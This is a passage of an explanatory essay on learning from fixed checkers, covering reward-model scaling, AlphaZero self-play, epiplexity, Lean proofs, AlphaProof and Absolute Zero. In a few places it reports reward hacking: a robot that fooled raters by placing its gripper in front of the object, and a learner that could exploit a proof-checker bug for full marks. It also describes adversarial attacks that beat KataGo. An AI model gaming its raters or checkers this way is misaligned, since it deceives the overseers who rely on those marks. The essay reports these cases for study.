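Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the result depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one based on a simplified model. Every possible answer has a true quality drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a random fraction p of answers is suitable for any given prompt. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the average gain in true quality is at most

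σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

whatever method the developer uses to learn from the comparisons.

M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The comparisons give no information about any other answer, so the learner can't do better than pick the best of those. The best of N draws from a normal distribution exceeds the mean by at most σ√(2 log N) on average, and setting N = 2pM gives the limit that depends on M. With σ = 1 and p = 1, a thousand comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.9, and a million allow 5.4. The limit that depends on K applies because a learner that stays close to its starting point can't concentrate on a few excellent answers.

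Under the independence assumption, a comparison gives no information about any other answers. Real reward models are useful because good answers share features, so this formula isn't a strict limit on real training. It still fitted the experiments by Aouad and colleagues well. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. When the labels had no random errors, √(log M) accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in peak quality. A plain logarithm did nearly as well, so the slow growth is better established than its exact form. The experiments didn't include human labels or reinforcement learning.

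In their model, true quality levels off instead of falling if the reward model scores each answer at its expected quality given the comparisons, because a higher score then means higher quality on average. The decline that Gao and colleagues measured therefore suggests that the reward models were wrong about unfamiliar answers, not just uncertain. Aouad and colleagues cite 2024 work by Rafailov and colleagues that found the same rise and fall in methods that fit the comparisons directly, without a separate reward model.

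### Refreshing the reward model

Developers can collect new comparisons of the learner's latest answers and fit a new reward model to them. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit for reinforcement learning. Suppose the learner covers a distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, each stage gains (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and the total is

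d(α − β log d) + βd log k.

Ten stages would add about 2.3βd. The formula must fail for large enough k, since it would otherwise allow unlimited gains. The paper didn't test either assumption. New reward models also wouldn't reduce the loss from ordinary random error.

When Christiano and colleagues used comparisons only from the beginning of training, they got poor results. In the video game Pong, the learner sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which produced endless rallies. The early comparisons covered only part of what makes good play, and no later comparisons corrected the reward model.

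A reward model that changes during training is no longer a fixed checker. But if the raters' standards stay the same, we can treat the raters as the fixed checker and the reward model as the learner's way of predicting their choices. The backflip is then an example of learning from a fixed checker that gave about 900 marks. Updating the reward model corrects its errors in predicting the raters' choices, but not the raters' own mistakes.

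### What a choice between two answers reveals

OpenAI describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects. It learned to fool the raters by holding its gripper between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping. More comparisons from the same camera would probably have rewarded the same trick.

Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, analyses comparisons in which raters may overlook something important. The log-odds that a rater chooses A over B are

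η + a(v(A) − v(B)),

where v is the value that a careful rater would assign, a measures how much attention the comparison gets, and η is a bias such as a preference for a familiar format. If raters split evenly, the answers may be equally good, or one may be much better in a way that few people notice. The choices alone can't distinguish these possibilities, and neither more of them nor a larger reward model changes that. Even with no bias, a tenfold drop in attention means that it takes about a hundred times as many choices to establish which answer is better.

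Uneven attention can also produce a wrong ranking even when most raters are right about every pair. In an example based on Xing's, answer A is better than B, and B is better than C. Raters compare each pair 100 times. A beats B 60 times and C 60 times, while B beats C 88 times because that difference is easy to see. When every pair has the same number of comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model ranks answers by total wins. B has 128 wins and A has 120, so the reward model ranks B first.

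Xing looked for signs of this in 15,001 votes on 32 language models from Chatbot Arena, where people compare two models' answers. No single set of scores fully explained the votes. Circular patterns, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, made up 4.2% of the variation, compared with about 2.5% expected by chance. The misfit was small, at about 0.003 bits per vote, and was no longer clearly significant when ties counted as half a win. It could also come from combining different people's votes on different questions, so it isn't direct evidence of inattention.

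Raters' response times could help separate close calls from overlooked differences. Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle. Each choice carried 0.33 bits about which bar was closer and almost nothing about how much closer. Response times carried 0.035 bits about the size of the difference, because people averaged 2.2 seconds on ties and 1.4 seconds on the easiest pairs. Another approach is to make the important difference easier to see. OpenAI fixed the grasping problem by adding thick white lines to the scene so that raters could judge depth.

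## Self-play from the rules of a game

The rules of a game give the correct result for every finished game, however strange the moves, whereas a reward model can misjudge answers unlike those in its training data. In self-play, a learner plays against copies of itself, so it has no teacher or stronger player to learn from, and the rules are its only source of feedback.

### A game small enough to solve

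Two players take turns removing one, two or three counters from a pile, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The checker does nothing until the pile is empty, then reports who took the last counter.

We can find the best way to play by working backwards. A player facing one, two or three counters takes them all and wins. A player facing four loses against good play, because every move leaves between one and three. With five, six or seven counters, the player to move can leave four and win. With eight, every move leaves five, six or seven, so the player to move also loses. The winning rule is to leave a multiple of four, because whenever the opponent then takes k counters, the player can always take 4 − k and leave the next lower multiple of four.

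The checker contains nothing about multiples of four, yet anyone who knows the rules can work this out without further information.

A learner can also find it by self-play. Suppose two copies first play at random, starting from piles of every size up to 14, and the learner records how often the player to move wins from each pile size. In the long run, that player wins 33% of the time from a pile of four and between 52% and 56% of the time from piles of five, six and seven. The learner then looks one move ahead and leaves its opponent the pile with the lowest win rate. This is enough to win from every winnable pile up to 13.

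From 14 counters, the learner makes a mistake. It should leave 12, but it leaves 13 because random players win slightly less often from 13 (49.5% of games) than from 12 (49.6%). A second round of games, played with the improved method, corrects this, because the player who moves from 12 now always loses and the player who moves from 13 always wins. The tally became more accurate because the learner played better, and the only outside feedback was who took the last counter.

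### How AlphaZero learns

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero follow the same plan, but they use a neural network instead of the tally and search much further than one move ahead. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes AlphaGo Zero, which plays only Go. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, by Silver, Hubert and colleagues, describes AlphaZero, which applies one algorithm to Go, chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess.

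The network starts with random weights. Given a position, it outputs a probability p(a) for each move a, and a value v that estimates the result for the player to move, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win.

Before each move, the program searches a tree of possible continuations by running hundreds of simulations. At each step of a simulation it follows the move with the highest

Q(a) + U(a), where U(a) is proportional to p(a) / (1 + N(a)).

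Q(a) is the average value of the positions the search has reached through that move, and N(a) is the number of times it has tried the move. Early on, the search tries the moves the network rates highest. But U(a) shrinks with every visit, so the search keeps returning to a move only if it leads to good positions. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program updates the averages for all the moves that led there. If the game is over at that point, the program uses the exact result under the rules instead of the network's evaluation.

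The share of visits that each move received is the search's recommendation, π(a). During training, the program chooses its move at random in these proportions. When the game ends, the rules give the result z, which is −1, 0 or 1. The program then adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce the loss

l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖².

The first term is small when the network's value is close to the game's result. The second is smallest when the network's probabilities match those from the search, and the third penalizes large weights.

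Suppose six counters are left, and the network gives probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to taking one, two and three. The search finds that taking two leaves the opponent with no good reply, and makes 92.5% of its visits to that move, 5% to taking one and 2.5% to taking three. The second term of the loss is then 1.20. If the network learned to match these proportions exactly, the term would fall to 0.31. Next time, the network would suggest the right move at once, and the search could use its simulations to look further ahead.

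The method depends on the search choosing better moves than the network does alone. Silver and colleagues say that it usually chooses much better ones. The search looks ahead, and near the end of a game it can use exact results. It also averages over many evaluations, which tends to cancel out the network's errors, as Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) point out in an earlier account of AlphaZero, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*.

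### A target for every move

A game of chess has three possible results, so each result carries at most log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. AlphaZero played 44 million training games of chess, according to Silver and colleagues (2017). Together, the results carry at most about 70 million bits, or 9 megabytes.

The search provides much more to learn from than the results do, because it gives the network a target at every move. AlphaZero trained on 700,000 batches of 4,096 positions, about 2.9 billion in total, or 65 for each game played. In the example with six counters, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the search's target and the network's probabilities is about 1.3 bits. If the divergence in chess averaged only a tenth of a bit per position, it would total about 290 million bits, four times the limit for the results. The comparison is rough because training may use the same position more than once.

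In AlphaZero's training, the network can learn to prefer a good move even in a lost game, because the search can still rank that move first. A language model trained on pass-or-fail marks gets no such help with its individual steps.

The program calculates the extra targets from its own network and the rules, not from a more informative checker. The rules, the starting weights and the random numbers together determine every target in the run, so the 290 million bits of corrections add no information in Shannon's sense.

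### How strong the programs became

| Program and game | Training | Opponent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, Go | 3 days, 4.9 million games | AlphaGo Lee | Won 100–0 |
| Larger AlphaGo Zero, Go | 40 days, 29 million games | AlphaGo Master | Won 89–11 |
| AlphaZero, chess | 9 hours | Stockfish | 155 wins, 6 losses, 839 draws |
| AlphaZero, shogi | 12 hours | Elmo | Won 91.2% of games |
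| AlphaZero, Go | 13 days | AlphaGo Zero | Won 61% of games |

AlphaGo Lee is the version that beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in 2016. AlphaGo Master had won all 60 of its online games against the strongest human professionals. Stockfish and Elmo were champion programs. Stockfish had been better than any human for some time, and Elmo had recently become so.

The short training times are misleading, because 5,000 specialised chips generated AlphaZero's games. Nine hours on 5,000 chips is about five years on one.

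Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to predict the moves of human Go experts. That network predicted professional moves better than AlphaGo Zero's did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of starting from random play. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many of the standard corner sequences that professionals play, and later came to choose previously unknown variations over them. It learned ladders, a type of long capturing sequence, only late in training, although they are among the first things human beginners learn.

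Some of this strength comes from search rather than the network's weights. On the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games, the larger AlphaGo Zero was rated 5,185. With the same weights but no search, always playing the move the network gave the highest probability, it was rated 3,055, slightly below the program that beat the European champion in 2015.

The designers also supplied a little more than the rules. According to the 2017 account, they matched the network's layout to the grid of the board, encoded how the pieces move, and scaled the random noise that encourages exploration to the typical number of legal moves. They also stopped very long games of chess and shogi and scored them as draws. This changed the checker slightly, because a win that took longer than the limit counted as a draw, so training gave the program no reason to look for such wins. A learner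 can't find mistakes in its rules by playing, because the rules determine who won. If a programmer had coded castling wrongly, AlphaZero would have learned to play well under the incorrect rule.

### A short description of a long calculation

The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program that prints x and then stops. A million repetitions of "01" have very low complexity, because a one-line program can print them. Most strings have no program much shorter than themselves. Fewer than one in a thousand strings of a given length have a program that is shorter than the string by ten bits or more, because there are too few short programs.

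Unlike entropy, Kolmogorov complexity applies to a single object and needs no probabilities. That makes it a natural way to ask how much information a trained network holds. AlphaZero's weights take up megabytes. But a program could print them by setting up the random starting network, playing all the training games and making all the updates. Such a program needs only the rules, the training algorithm and a short seed for generating the random numbers. If the run is exactly repeatable, the complexity of the weights can't exceed the length of this program, which is small. The general result is

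K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c,

where f is any calculation and c is a constant that doesn't depend on x. Calculating something from x adds no more than the length of the instructions.

The same holds for perfect play. A complete table of the best move in every chess position would be too big to store, but a few pages of code could print it by working backwards from every finished game, as we did with the counters. The code would need an impractical amount of time and memory, but Kolmogorov complexity depends only on the code's length. By this measure, the table contains hardly more information than the rules.

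### Information that somebody can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define information relative to what an observer is able to compute. Let V be the set of prediction methods available to the observer. Each method f takes the evidence x and gives a probability f[x](y) to each possible answer y. The observer's remaining uncertainty is the average number of bits left over after using the best available method,

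H_V(Y | X) = min over f in V of the average of −log₂ f[X](Y),

and usable information is how much the evidence reduces it:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

Here H_V(Y) is the uncertainty when the observer has no evidence. If V contains every possible method, these are Shannon's quantities again.

The counter game shows the difference. Suppose all pile sizes from 1 to 1,000 are equally likely, and the question is whether the player to move can force a win. The answer is "no" for a quarter of the piles, so its entropy is 0.81 bits. The pile size determines the answer, so the mutual information between them is also 0.81 bits. But an observer who can only treat piles above a certain size differently from those below it gets less than 0.01 bits from even the best cut-off, because the losing piles are spread evenly, at every fourth number.

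Now somebody divides each pile size by four and passes on only the remainder. The answer is "no" when the remainder is zero and "yes" otherwise, so a cut-off between zero and one always gives the right answer. The usable information rises from nearly zero to 0.81 bits, even though the remainder is computed from the pile size and contains less Shannon information.

Xu and colleagues give the example of intercepted coded messages. The encrypted text contains everything the plain text does, but a reader who can't break the code can use almost none of it until it is decrypted. The idea has since become a standard way to examine neural networks. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes how a network's internal activity can contain full information about a quantity in a form that simple linear methods can hardly use.

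AlphaZero's training resembles the division by four. The position and the rules already fix the best move, so the conditional entropy H(Y | X) is zero, but no player can work out that move from the rules in the time available. After training, one pass through the network gives a good guess at the move.

### Epiplexity

Usable information concerns a particular prediction, such as who is winning, but doesn't measure how much a learner has to store to make it. Finzi and colleagues propose a measure called epiplexity to capture that amount. It builds on an idea from data compression. One can send a large dataset by sending a program that models it, followed by whatever the model fails to predict. A longer program takes more bits to send but may leave less to correct.

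Let X be the data, and consider only programs P that run within a time limit T. The best of them, P*, minimises the total

|P| + average of log₂ (1/P(X)),

where |P| is the length of the program in bits and P(X) is the probability that it gives to the data. The epiplexity of X is the length of P*. The second part of the total is the time-bounded entropy, the information that still looks random to an observer with this much time.

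A record of coin tosses has high entropy but almost no epiplexity, since the best model is a line of code that assigns every sequence the same probability. A repeating pattern has little entropy or epiplexity. Epiplexity is high when there is a lot to learn and the learner can't avoid learning it by running a short program for longer.

Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. The simpler method uses the loss curve, which records how many bits it takes to encode each new piece of data during training. The estimate is the area between this curve and the final loss. Suppose the loss falls steadily from 3 bits per token to 1 bit over the first million tokens and then stays there. Over those million tokens, the loss averages 1 bit per token above its final value, so the estimate is a million bits. On random data the loss never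 falls, and on very simple data it falls at once, so the area is small in both cases.

This method is a heuristic that doesn't guarantee a program of the estimated length. A stricter method trains a student network on data that a teacher network generates, and counts the bits needed to specify that data given what the student already predicts. This gives an actual description of the student, but usually takes two to ten times as long to run. The simpler method's estimate is typically several times larger, though the two methods ranked the datasets in these experiments similarly. For both methods, Finzi and colleagues also have to find the best network size and training length for a given amount of computing.

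### Three rules of equal length

Finzi and colleagues used elementary cellular automata to test whether computation can create something to learn. Each automaton is a row of cells that are either 0 or 1. At every step, each cell's new value depends on its current value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible combinations of values, so eight bits can specify the whole update rule.

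They started with random rows of 64 cells, applied a rule 48 times, and trained language models to predict the final row from the first. They compared three rules.

| Rule | What the model faced | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | A simple repeating pattern, which it learned quickly | Low | Low |
| 30 | Apparent randomness, on which it made no progress | High | Low |
| 54 | Structures it could partly predict, with slow, continuing progress | Medium | High |

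Each of the three rules takes eight bits to specify and the same amount of work to apply. They add almost the same amount of information to the starting rows, as measured by Kolmogorov complexity or Shannon entropy. But for a learner with limited time, one rule produced almost nothing, another produced noise, and the third produced something worth learning. Computation can therefore create learnable structure, though it often fails to do so.

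Finzi and colleagues also used Rule 54 to study what happens when the learner gets more computing. They compared models that predicted the final row directly with models that could write out the rows in between. The direct models did better at first, and as computing increased they learned more about the patterns that travel along the row and collide. Above a certain amount of computing, the models that could write out the rows in between suddenly became better. They had probably learned the short rule itself and were applying it step by step, so the estimated epiplexity dropped sharply.

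Like those models, a chess player with unlimited time would need only the rules. Players with less time also need openings, tactics and a sense of which positions are good, which take far more space to write down than the rules. On this account, AlphaZero's weights are large because its computer is too slow to search the whole game.

In another experiment, Finzi and colleagues trained two models on records of human chess games, one with the moves before the final position and the other with the final position first. The second order is harder, because the model has to work out how the game could have reached that position, and this order had higher epiplexity. After further training, the second model did about as well as the first at chess puzzles and clearly better at judging which side was ahead.

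They stress that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee good results on a new task. It measures how much structure a learner has absorbed, and that structure may be irrelevant elsewhere. For example, AlphaZero used the same algorithm to learn three games, but *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained on chess can't play Go well.

Finzi and colleagues prove, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that there are data whose epiplexity grows at least with the logarithm of the data's size. The proof doesn't guarantee the much larger amounts in their experiments, which are estimates. None of the experiments described here measures AlphaZero, so the claim that its training created megabytes of structure is a plausible inference from simpler systems.

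### Has anything been added?

A defender of the classical theory can accept all of this and still say that AlphaZero learned nothing beyond the rules, because mutual information satisfies the data processing inequality even though usable information doesn't. On this view, the rules already determined the value of every chess position, and training only made those values accessible.

This reply is correct about the theorem, but "only access" understates the change. Suppose one person has the rules of chess and another has the trained network and a computer to run it. By Shannon's measure they have the same information about the game, but the second can beat the world champion. Training the network took millions of games, and the first person would have to do a similar amount of work to catch up. AlphaZero knows a great deal that its checker doesn't contain, if knowing something means being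 able to use it. If knowing only requires evidence that settles the matter, then anyone who has read the rules knows perfect chess, which most people would find a very odd use of the word.

### Teaching grandmasters

We can test whether the weights contain knowledge, rather than just a capacity for fast calculation, by seeing whether a person can learn it from them. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried this with four top chess grandmasters in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023).

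The researchers searched AlphaZero's network for concepts, which they define as units of knowledge that help with a task. They represented each concept as a direction in the network's internal activity, using as few components as possible while still meeting the concept's defining conditions. Many of the concepts concerned plans, so they searched using whole sequences of moves as well as single positions.

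Schut and colleagues used two filters to remove most of the uninteresting candidates. They kept a concept only if it could be taught to another AI system that didn't already have it, and if it contained something that appeared in the network's activity on AlphaZero's games but not on human games. They then picked positions that illustrated each remaining concept and turned them into puzzles.

In one position, most players would capture on the h-file with a rook to continue their attack near the enemy king. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to c1 and regroups its pieces on the other side of the board. According to its calculations, only this plan keeps the advantage.

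The grandmasters first tried puzzles by themselves, then studied AlphaZero's moves in positions that showed the same concepts. Afterwards, all four found AlphaZero's choices more often, and their comments suggested that they understood the plans. The concepts often combined familiar ideas in ways that go against traditional principles.

This is good evidence that some of what AlphaZero learned is more than calculation. The grandmasters couldn't search thousands of positions a second, so whatever they learned had to be simple enough for a person to use. They also learned it from a small number of examples, although AlphaZero had needed millions of games to find it. The evidence that the ideas were new is somewhat weaker. The filter compared AlphaZero's games with a collection of human ones, and an idea missing from those might still have been familiar to some players. The study also had only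 four participants, and agreeing with AlphaZero more often doesn't necessarily mean winning more games.

### Positions that self-play never reaches

In the counter game, suppose every game starts from 14 counters. Good players always begin by leaving 12, so once both copies play well, neither faces a pile of 13. The checker could still mark games from 13 correctly, but no such games occur. A learner that keeps a tally for each pile retains its old figure for 13. A neural network may lose what it learned about 13, because later updates change the same weights.

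In Go, this problem lets much weaker players beat the strongest programs. KataGo, a Go program that learned mainly by self-play, is far stronger than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a program trained to defeat it. The attacking program leads KataGo to form a group of stones that closes into a ring, then captures the group, which KataGo treats as safe until it is too late to save it.

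The attack worked even when KataGo examined up to ten million positions per move, thousands of times as many as AlphaZero did in training. This is probably because averaging the network's evaluations cancels errors only if some are too high and others too low. If the network rates every position with such a ring as safe, the average will have the same error.

One of the paper's authors, an experienced Go player, learned to carry out the attack without a computer and won convincingly against several superhuman programs. People therefore knew, or could easily see, something about Go that those programs had not learned from millions of games. That knowledge follows from the rules, as does everything the programs did learn.

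KataGo's developers tried adding positions from the attacks to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a new attacking program still beat the December 2023 version in 65% of games. The developers then added positions from that attack, and another program beat the May 2024 version in 56% of games, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move. Both win rates are lower than the original attack's, so the extra training probably helped. The rings in the later attacks had different shapes, but a human could easily handle all of them.

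## Proof checkers and models that set their own problems

A Go program that trains by self-play practises only on positions that come up in its own games. Mathematics has no starting position, and a proof checker can check an attempted proof of any statement written in its language. The statements to practise on must therefore be chosen, and some recent systems let the model choose them.

### What a proof checker contains

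Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs so precisely that a computer can check them. One such statement is that the sum of two even numbers is even. If a and b are even, then a = 2m and b = 2n for some whole numbers m and n, so a + b = 2(m + n), which is even by definition. Lean's kernel, the small program at its core, checks that every step of a proof follows from the axioms, the definitions or something already proved. Lean treats a statement as a type and a proof as an object of that type, so checking a proof is like checking that a program declared to return a number does return one.

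The kernel has no list of true theorems. A proof that passes shows that its statement follows from the axioms, but a provable statement can also have a proof that fails, such as a bad proof of Pythagoras's theorem. No program could hold the full list in usable form either, because Church and Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every statement, whether it has a proof. A computer could try all possible texts in order of length and would eventually find a proof of any provable statement, but if there is no proof, the search never ends. The search is impractical even for short proofs, since an alphabet of 50 symbols allows about 10¹⁷⁰ texts of 100 symbols.

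A learner can't discover a fault in its proof checker from its marks, just as it can't discover a fault in the rules of a game that way. If a bug let the kernel accept a proof that 0 = 1, the learner could use it to prove anything and get full marks. Mistakes in translating a problem into Lean are a more common risk. For example, Lean's subtraction on the counting numbers gives 2 − 3 = 0, because those numbers include no negatives. Someone who forgets this may get a valid proof of a statement they didn't mean.

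### AlphaProof

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which Hubert and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025, applies AlphaZero's method to Lean. A position is a list of what remains to be proved, a move is a proof step, and the program wins when nothing remains. A network suggests steps and estimates how much work is left, while a search explores possible continuations. The network had first trained on text, computer code and proofs people wrote in Lean, whereas AlphaZero's started from random weights.

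There were too few problems in Lean to train on, so DeepMind used a language model to translate problems from ordinary mathematical language into millions of formal statements. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove each statement itself, so nobody had to supply the proofs. Mistranslated statements were still usable because Lean could check a proof or disproof of those too. For the hardest problems, AlphaProof generated many variants, such as special cases, and trained on them before returning to the original.

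People translated the problems of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad into Lean by hand. AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including one that only five contestants solved. A separate system solved the geometry problem, bringing DeepMind's score to 28 out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. Some solutions took days, whereas contestants have nine hours in total.

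AlphaProof found proofs that were not in its checker or in an answer key used in its training. But the olympiad's organisers already had solutions to the problems, so the result doesn't show that a learner can solve a problem people can't.

### Open problems in 2026

More recent results do concern previously unsolved problems. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published in August 2026, recalls that one of the company's unreleased models had disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture in May. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. The August release added ten results on other problems, all open for at least a decade, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026).

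Quartz (2026) reports that all ten came with Lean proofs containing no "sorry", the word that tells Lean to accept a step without proof. Readers still have to check that the formal statements match the original problems, which takes far less work than checking 249 pages of argument.

In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi quotes an OpenAI statement that the model first found the arguments, people then used it to prepare manuscripts, and it wrote the Lean versions last. OpenAI estimated that finding the solutions cost about $2,000 at an earlier model's prices. In September the company announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion. Mint reports in *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* that the model took about 88 hours to develop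 the solution and 17 more to formalise and verify it. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Google have also reported advances.

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, in 372 groups of related results. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company posed about 4,000 problems to an unreleased model and published the results it judged significant enough. The average result took as much computing as ChatGPT Pro uses in three hours of thinking. One manuscript claims that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The Riemann hypothesis would lower that limit to 1/2.

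Many of the manuscripts have Lean versions, but a company representative quoted in Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* said that OpenAI released about half the results without full verification. Less than 24 hours after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts for errors, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The cause was a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that two others relied on. OpenAI revised another 14. Lean would have rejected a complete version of the faulty argument at the wrong sign.

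Mint credits researchers with finding the mistakes, while Fakti.bg reports OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found them. Mathematicians may need months to review a single major result, so three withdrawals in one day are little guide to how many errors remain. An independent panel of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted had not endorsed the findings, according to IBTimes Australia.

If even a few of these proofs hold up, a model has gone beyond every answer key, because nobody had the answers. Outsiders can't tell how much of this came from training against a fixed checker, because OpenAI hasn't published enough about the training to separate the effect of checked proofs from that of other methods. It also hasn't named the model or released its prompts. Much of the model's ability may also come from the mathematics it read in pretraining. A Lean proof written after the argument shows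 that the argument is correct, but it doesn't show how the model learned to find it.

### What the axioms leave out

A fixed proof system can establish only what follows from its axioms, however much computing a learner has. Gödel proved in 1931 that if such a system is consistent, is strong enough for arithmetic and has axioms that a program can list, there are true statements about whole numbers that it can't prove.

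Goodstein's theorem is a natural example. It says that certain sequences of whole numbers can grow enormous but always come back down to zero. Peano's axioms, the usual ones for arithmetic, can't prove this, but stronger axioms about infinite sets can. A checker with only Peano's axioms would never accept a learner's proof of the theorem. If its maker added the stronger axioms, the learner would have a different checker. Lean's axioms are strong enough for nearly all published mathematics, so this limit is very high.

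Chaitin's theorem gives a related limit in terms of Kolmogorov complexity K(x), the length of the shortest program that prints x. For any proof system of the kind Gödel considered, there is a number L such that the system can't prove

K(x) > L

for any particular string x.

To see why, imagine a program that searches all possible proofs for one showing that some string has complexity above 20,000 bits, and then prints that string. Suppose the rules of proof and the search take 10,000 bits of code, and the number 20,000 takes a few dozen more. If the search succeeds, a program of little more than 10,000 bits has printed a string that supposedly needs more than 20,000. A consistent system can't contain such a proof, so the search never succeeds.

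Yet nearly all million-bit strings have complexity above 20,000. Someone who tosses a coin a million times can be practically certain that no 20,000-bit program prints the result, but this system cannot prove it.

A few axioms can have infinitely many consequences, some of them very long and hard to find. People sometimes take Chaitin's theorem to mean that one can't get more out of a set of axioms than one put in, but it concerns only statements that a particular string has no short description. A learner that looks for the shortest explanation of some data may find a very short one, but past a certain length it can't prove that nothing shorter exists. The theorem doesn't prevent anyone from proving results about spheres or prime numbers, where the time needed to find a proof is usually the tighter limit.

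### Absolute Zero

AlphaProof's training problems were mostly based on problems written by people. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had a language model write its own. As proposer, the model writes a problem about a short computer program, and as solver, it tries to answer it. Python runs the programs and serves as the rule checker.

Each problem has a program, an input and the resulting output, and hides one of them.

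| Problem | What the solver sees | What it must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | Program and input | The output |
| Abduction | Program and output | An input that gives that output |
| Induction | Some inputs with their outputs, and a short description | A program that also works on hidden examples |

Suppose the program squares a number and adds one, and the output is 26. Python accepts either 5 or −5 as the input, because it runs the program on the solver's answer instead of comparing that answer with a stored one. Before a problem enters training, Python runs the program twice to check that the outputs match, and a filter rejects programs that use certain risky software packages.

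A correct answer earns the solver a reward of 1. The proposer's reward depends on the solver's success rate r over several attempts:

reward = 1 − r if 0 < r < 1, and 0 if r is 0 or 1.

If the solver makes eight attempts at a problem, the proposer gets a reward of 0.5 when four are correct and 0.875 when only one is. It gets nothing for problems the solver always or never solves. The formula therefore gives the highest reward for the hardest problems the solver can occasionally solve, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty. Badly formatted responses incur a penalty in either role.

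The process began with a single example, a program that returns its input unchanged. Training then raised the average score of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model from 56.6% to 61.6% on programming tests and from 23.9% to 39.1% on mathematics tests, although none of the training problems came from those tests. Its overall average rose to 50.4%, 1.8 points above that of the best comparable model trained on problems that people had collected. Larger models gained more: the overall average rose by 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters and by 13.2 at 14 billion.

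Several models trained on human-written mathematics problems still did better on mathematics, averaging up to 45.8%. Qwen's general instruction-trained model of the same size averaged 37.0% without any of this training, so part of the gain may come from abilities the model already had from pretraining. "Zero" refers only to the problems written for reward training, because the model had been trained on an enormous amount of human code and mathematics before it generated its first problem.

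As with AlphaZero, the marks added no information in Shannon's sense, but each one gave the model the result of a calculation that it might have got wrong.

### Why such loops stall

Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) report in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* that loops of this kind often improve quickly and then stop improving or get worse. In Absolute Zero, they say, the proposer tended to write trivial problems, such as programs that return their input unchanged. Two later systems peaked early and then declined.

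In chess self-play, a player that improves also faces a stronger opponent, because the opponent is a copy of it. In Absolute Zero, the same model writes and solves the problems, but getting better at solving them doesn't automatically make it better at writing them. The slides for Liu, Qi and colleagues' *Position* (2026) point out that the writer and solver aren't playing a zero-sum game, and that the process is closer to a curriculum the model arranges for itself.

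Liu and colleagues argue that the loop of setting and solving problems keeps producing data but stops giving the solver anything new to learn. They measure this with epiplexity, the amount of structure that a learner with limited computing can extract. A useful problem is much easier to set and check than to solve, such as factoring the product of two primes. The solver has nothing left to learn if the gap in difficulty is too small, and it also learns nothing if the gap is so large that the answers look random to it, as with 300-digit primes.

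They recommend that developers pass improvements in the solver back to the proposer and the checker, for example by having the stronger solver write solutions and then working backwards to new problems. They also recommend giving the model more parameters or more time to think as the problems become richer, and having the system search for outside material, such as documents related to its recent failures, to base new problems on.

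Their experiments support the diagnosis better than the remedies. Using the three kinds of problem from Absolute Zero, they found that stronger proposers wrote problems with more learnable structure, and that induction problems had much more of it than the other two kinds. As solver size increased, the amount of learnable structure first rose and then fell, which they attribute to the largest models memorising answers. Over repeated rounds of self-play, it fluctuated sharply instead of growing. They did not show that a system with all three remedies keeps improving. They acknowledge that epiplexity is a new measure that few others have tested, and that learnable structure isn't always useful for the task.

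AlphaZero is a partial counterexample, since it improved for a long time with a network of fixed size and no outside material. But it played against a copy of itself, so its opponent always matched its strength, and the game was complex enough that both copies still had more to learn.

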